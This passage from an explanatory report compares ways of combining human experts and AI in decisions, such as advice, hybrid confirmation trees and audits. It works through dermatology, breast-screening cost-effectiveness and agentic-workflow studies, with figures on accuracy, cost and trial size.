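To tell the two apart, the clinic needs moles with known diagnoses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* recommends periodically testing clinicians on comparable cases without AI, taking into account their earlier unaided ability and the difficulty of the cases. If the clinic also ran each new version of its software on the test photographs, it could track both the dermatologists' skill and the number of errors they share with the software. Dermatologists would probably try harder on a test than during ordinary work,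 so the test would be better at detecting lost skill than lost effort. To detect lost effort, the clinic would have to mix the test photographs into ordinary work without identifying them.

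## Which arrangement suits which task?

An HCT usually makes fewer mistakes than one advised person but takes more work, so an organisation has to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra work. For every 1,000 moles, the clinic's HCT would need 380 tie-breaks and make about 72 fewer mistakes than advised dermatologists would, or about 5 extra judgments for each mistake avoided. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the first person and the algorithm disagreed on about 33% of cases and the pooled accuracy gain was 4.45 percentage points, so each mistake avoided took about 7 extra judgments.

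The price varies widely between tasks. It was also about 7 for predicting rearrest, but 10 for the larger set of skin images, 23 for the less experienced endoscopists and 100 for the beer reviews, where the HCT hardly helped. It depends on how much better a tie-breaker is at settling disputes than the person who received the advice:

extra judgments per mistake avoided = 1 / (share of disputes the tie-breaker gets right − share the advised person gets right)

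The clinic's tie-breakers get 70% of disputes right and its advised dermatologists get 51%, so using tie-breakers adds one correct decision for about every 5 disputes (1 / 0.19). With tie-breakers like those in the ten datasets, the 70% drops to 62%, and it takes about 9 disputes to add one correct decision.

*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) puts the staff cost of one mammogram reading in Britain at £25.11. If reading a mole cost the same, the clinic would pay between about £130 and £225 for each mistake avoided. That is a low price for catching a melanoma that would have been missed, but far too much for correcting the category of a beer review.

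In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues suggest a similar test for organisations that use one person per case: adopt the HCT if the mistakes it prevents cost more than the extra judgments. But they compare the HCT with a person working alone, which makes it seem to need fewer extra judgments per mistake avoided (3 for the clinic). An organisation that already owns the software should compare the HCT with advice, and also consider advice followed by a second opinion on any remaining disagreement, which would require only about 3.5 extra judgments per mistake avoided at the clinic. For organisations that already use panels, Berger and colleagues suggest a simpler rule: switch if the AI is at least as accurate as the average member.

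### The price of a human reader in breast screening

A full budget also includes the costs that follow the decision. Hill and Roadevin simulated the British breast screening programme, using the changes in accuracy found in the Stockholm trial. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. Replacing one of the two readers with AI saved £31 per woman invited and slightly improved health. Keeping both readers and adding AI improved health the most, but it cost £317,000 per QALY, above the usual British limit of £20,000.

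Using AI alone saved £160 per woman. Keeping one human reader gained about 0.0001 more QALYs per woman than AI alone and cost £128 more, or roughly £1.3 million per QALY. However, the health estimate for AI alone is too uncertain to rule out harm. In the Stockholm trial, two radiologists discussed every case that the AI flagged, so the "AI alone" figures still depended on people.

By contrast, *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (2025) supports having one person as well as AI read low-risk mammograms. In the model, leaving these mammograms to AI alone saved about €21,000 in screening costs but lost 3.6 QALYs, so the human reading costs only about €5,800 per QALY gained.

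*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* finds that specificity matters most, because each false alarm leads to more scans and biopsies. AI-assisted reading was the best value if the health system would pay less than 30,000 Singapore dollars per QALY, and AI alone was the best value above about 35,000 to 40,000. Because answers to nearly the same question differ this much, an organisation should use its own costs and accuracies.

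### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, every mistake has counted equally, which makes little sense for moles. Dermatologists worried about juries might remove every mole that either they or the software flags. If half of the moles are malignant, this rule leads to 3 missed cancers and 22 needless removals per 100 moles, compared with 8.7 of each in the HCT. It is better than the HCT if missing a cancer is more than about 2.3 times as bad as removing a harmless mole, and it never needs a second dermatologist.

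Campagner and colleagues call this rule "Diagnostic Alertness", and its opposite, which acts only if both parties flag a case, "Diagnostic Skepticism". They note that the first can work well when a disease is common and the second when it is rare. Based on the clinic's numbers, if only one mole in 100 were malignant, Diagnostic Alertness would lead to about 230 extra needless removals for each extra cancer it caught, and the HCT would look much more attractive.

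### When to choose advice, an HCT or neither

Relative accuracy is the easiest condition to check. The table assumes that errors are independent and that people who disagree with the advice accept it 34% of the time when it is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong.

| People alone | Algorithm alone | Advice | HCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 87% | 64% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 73% | 78% |
| 70% | 80% | 75% | 83% |
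| 70% | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 97% |

The HCT does best when people and the algorithm are about equally accurate. The 97% figure is probably too high, though, because very accurate judges tend to get the same few hard cases wrong.

In the first and fourth rows, the algorithm should work alone if the law and the public allow it. If a person has to decide, telling people how accurate the algorithm is may work better than an HCT, as it did with the hotel reviews in the first row. If both the people and the algorithm are near chance, neither arrangement can make the decision reliable. With people at 52% and an algorithm at 55%, an HCT would be right 54.5% of the time, and the organisation would do better to spend the money on better information.

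Shared errors increase the number of extra judgments an HCT needs to avoid each mistake. If shared errors doubled at the clinic, that number would be between 5 and 20, depending on whose errors the tie-breaker tended to repeat.

Advice has an advantage when only the first person to judge a case knows a decisive fact, as with the dried blood that looked like a mole. The HCT would lose its lead over advice if this happened with 7 moles in 100 and the photographs misled both the software and the tie-breaker. With tie-breakers like those in the ten datasets, 4 moles in 100 would be enough to erase the lead.

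*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reaches a related conclusion using a theoretical model in which people treat the AI's answer as fresh evidence, even when it comes partly from facts they have already considered. If the person and the AI share little information, advice helps, and the pair can outperform either one alone. If they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because the person counts the same evidence twice. If they share most of it, the more accurate of the two should always decide alone.

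An HCT needs a second person to break ties, which can rule it out when time or staff are short. A colleague can review a photograph of a mole later, but a patient in an emergency department often can't wait, and a clinic with one dermatologist has no colleague to ask. If several people are available and one is much better than the rest, an HCT makes good use of that person as the tie-breaker, because they see only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

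In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people spent about 45 seconds on a statement when they saw the AI's probability and 48 seconds when they didn't. An HCT with the same people would take about 68 seconds of work per statement. Calculations for that experiment suggest it would be 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate than advice, so each mistake avoided would take 6 to 13 minutes of extra work. Letting the AI decide the clear cases took only 20 seconds of human work per statement and was more accurate than advice, so an organisation that is allowed to automate some decisions should try that first.

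Finally, if one person must be able to explain the whole decision to a patient or a court, advice is the simpler choice.

### Running a local trial

Published averages can't tell a clinic how often its own dermatologists and software fail on the same moles. As Peng and colleagues proved, knowing how accurate each party is doesn't settle which way of combining them is safe. A trial on past cases could fill the gap:

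1. Choose moles with known diagnoses that the software did not see in training. Include moles that dermatologists left in place and followed for years, because otherwise the trial can't count missed cancers.
2. Show each mole to three dermatologists, chosen at random. Two judge it unaided. The third records an answer, sees the software's and records a final answer.
3. Run the software on the same moles at the threshold the clinic intends to use.
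4. Count how often each party is right, how many errors the dermatologists share with the software and with each other, and how much correct and wrong advice the third dermatologist accepts.
5. Calculate the results of every arrangement from the same answers, including the software alone and advice followed by a second dermatologist. Compare missed cancers, needless removals and minutes of work.

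The two unaided answers matter because people who expect advice may put less effort into their first answer. Before it sees the results, the clinic should also decide how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless removal. It should choose any senior tie-breakers then too, so that it doesn't mistake luck for skill. If the sample contains a higher share of cancers than ordinary work does, the clinic has to reweight the counts.

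The tables that Campagner and colleagues compiled for seven clinical studies are a good template for the fourth step. The clinic should first check how often people are right when they overrule the software. If the dermatologists are more accurate than the software, the first check should instead be how often the software is right when its answer prevails over theirs.

The clinic would need roughly 1,000 to 1,500 moles in the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the HCT and advice. With only 100 moles, the margin of error on that difference would be about 10 points either way, which is larger than any gain in the ten datasets.

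A trial on past cases still leaves out real tie-breakers, who know that somebody disagreed. The next stage could follow the example of Agarwal and colleagues, who used their first stage to predict the accuracy of every policy in their second to within 1.6 points. Even so, people who saw the AI's probability for every statement were 1.2 points less accurate in the second stage than in the first. A drop that size could hide a small improvement, so the clinic should run the old and new arrangements at the same time and assign patients to them at random.

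### Auditing the cases that nobody disputes

Once an HCT is running, the clinic can watch the dispute rate from the first week. With 200 moles a week, it should expect about 76 disputes, give or take 14. A jump may mean that the threshold is wrong, as it was at the English screening sites. A drop to about 50 could be good or bad, and the clinic can find out which only by checking cases where the dermatologist and the software agreed.

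The laboratory already examines the moles that both call malignant, so the audit should concentrate on those that both call benign. At the clinic, about 10% of these are cancers. In a random sample of 200, an audit should find about 19. If shared errors doubled, it should find about 32, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

An ordinary colleague would make a poor auditor. A dermatologist who is right 70% of the time would wrongly flag 28 harmless moles for every 7 cancers caught, and would still miss 3 cancers. For the audit, the clinic would need a panel of specialists or years of follow-up. The clinic should also mix in disputed moles, so that the panel can't assume two judges have already cleared every mole.

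Proving that shared errors are rare takes much more work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a standard rule: to be 95% sure that an error rate is no higher than q, one needs about 3/q audited cases in a row without an error. To show that at most 1% of the agreed "benign" moles are cancers, the clinic would need about 300 audits in a row that found no cancer. If only one mole in 100 were malignant, about one in 900 of these moles would be a cancer, and confirming a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such audits. Several clinics could pool their audits. Each could also audit moles that the software scored just below its threshold, which would catch more cancers per audit but would not give a reliable estimate of the overall rate.

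### When the answer isn't yes or no

Berger and colleagues tested the HCT only on questions with two answers, though they expect that it could also work on open-ended problems. For other tasks, such as scoring essays, somebody has to define agreement first. Shared wording or figures would be a poor test for reports, since two good ones on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common and two bad ones may contain the same wrong figure.

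*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) shows how hard this is even for a fairly simple task. People and five language models assigned codes to 2,210 messages, a common way of analysing text in the social sciences. Jaccard similarity measures agreement by dividing the number of codes both judges chose by the number that either chose. If a person picks A and B and a model picks B and C, their similarity is one third. The average was 0.30 between people and models and about 0.52 between people.

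People and models chose exactly the same codes for only 13.5% to 17.6% of messages, depending on the model, so an HCT that required an exact match would send more than 80% to a tie-breaker. A looser rule would settle more messages without a tie-breaker but accept more wrong codes. Replacing the person with a second model would also reduce disputes, because some pairs of models had a similarity as high as 0.68, but those models may agree because they share the same biases.

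The other obstacle is the time a second attempt takes. Lijo imagines an analyst who needs 90 minutes to write a one-page brief, or 34 minutes to check an AI's draft against the sources and fix two wrong figures. In an HCT, the first analyst would write a whole brief without seeing the AI's. If a second analyst had to write another one 38% of the time, each brief would take an average of 124 minutes of analysts' time. Even if the HCT prevented one more faulty brief in every 20 than checking did, preventing it would take 30 extra hours of work.

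Comparing only the most important parts takes less work and still preserves some independence. Before opening the AI's draft, an analyst could look up the three most important figures and write down a recommendation. Before reading the AI's code, a programmer could write down which files the change may touch and what the program should do afterwards. If these answers match the AI's, the work goes ahead. If they don't, a colleague looks at the difference. This idea is untested, and it would miss mistakes in anything the person didn't write down.

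Otherwise, the person checks the AI's draft, which is a form of advice. Lijo calculates when checking stops being worthwhile:

break-even error rate = average time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it)

If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with after release, the break-even error rate is 0.85%. A reviewer should keep checking unless at least 352 audited drafts in a row have been free of errors. Overestimating the AI can lead a reviewer to check too little. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked briefs with nine figures each. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the real rate. People may behave differently, but they also have less reason to check if they believe errors are rare.

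The best arrangement also depends on the value of the work. *UpBench* (2025) compares ways of doing real freelance jobs by their chance of success, their cost and the value of the finished job. An AI alone is the best choice for low-value jobs, an AI with human help for more valuable ones, and a person alone for the most valuable. Better AI should raise the job values at which human help, and then a person alone, becomes the best choice.

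An organisation with many similar tasks can replace agreement with a tested rule for releasing AI answers. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems in which one AI writes an answer and another scores it, with several attempts allowed. Experts first judge a sample of the answers that would pass at various scores. The organisation then uses a statistical test to find combinations of passing score and number of attempts whose error rate is convincingly below a chosen limit. It adopts the one that releases the most answers and sends everything else to an expert.

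With a 5% error limit and only one combination of passing score and number of attempts to test, 59 correct answers in a row would be enough for 95% confidence. Testing ten passing scores and several numbers of attempts raises this to about 125 for a given score, because a bad combination is more likely to pass by luck when more are tested. On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as experts judged more of the sample, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simply trusting consistently high scores from the checking AI either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

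Experts still had to handle three-quarters of the questions, and the method works only where they can tell whether an answer is right. Cho and Sun point out that software can pass many automated tests and still fail in a situation nobody tested. Their guarantee also assumes that both AIs stay the same, so an organisation that installs a new model needs its experts to judge a new sample.
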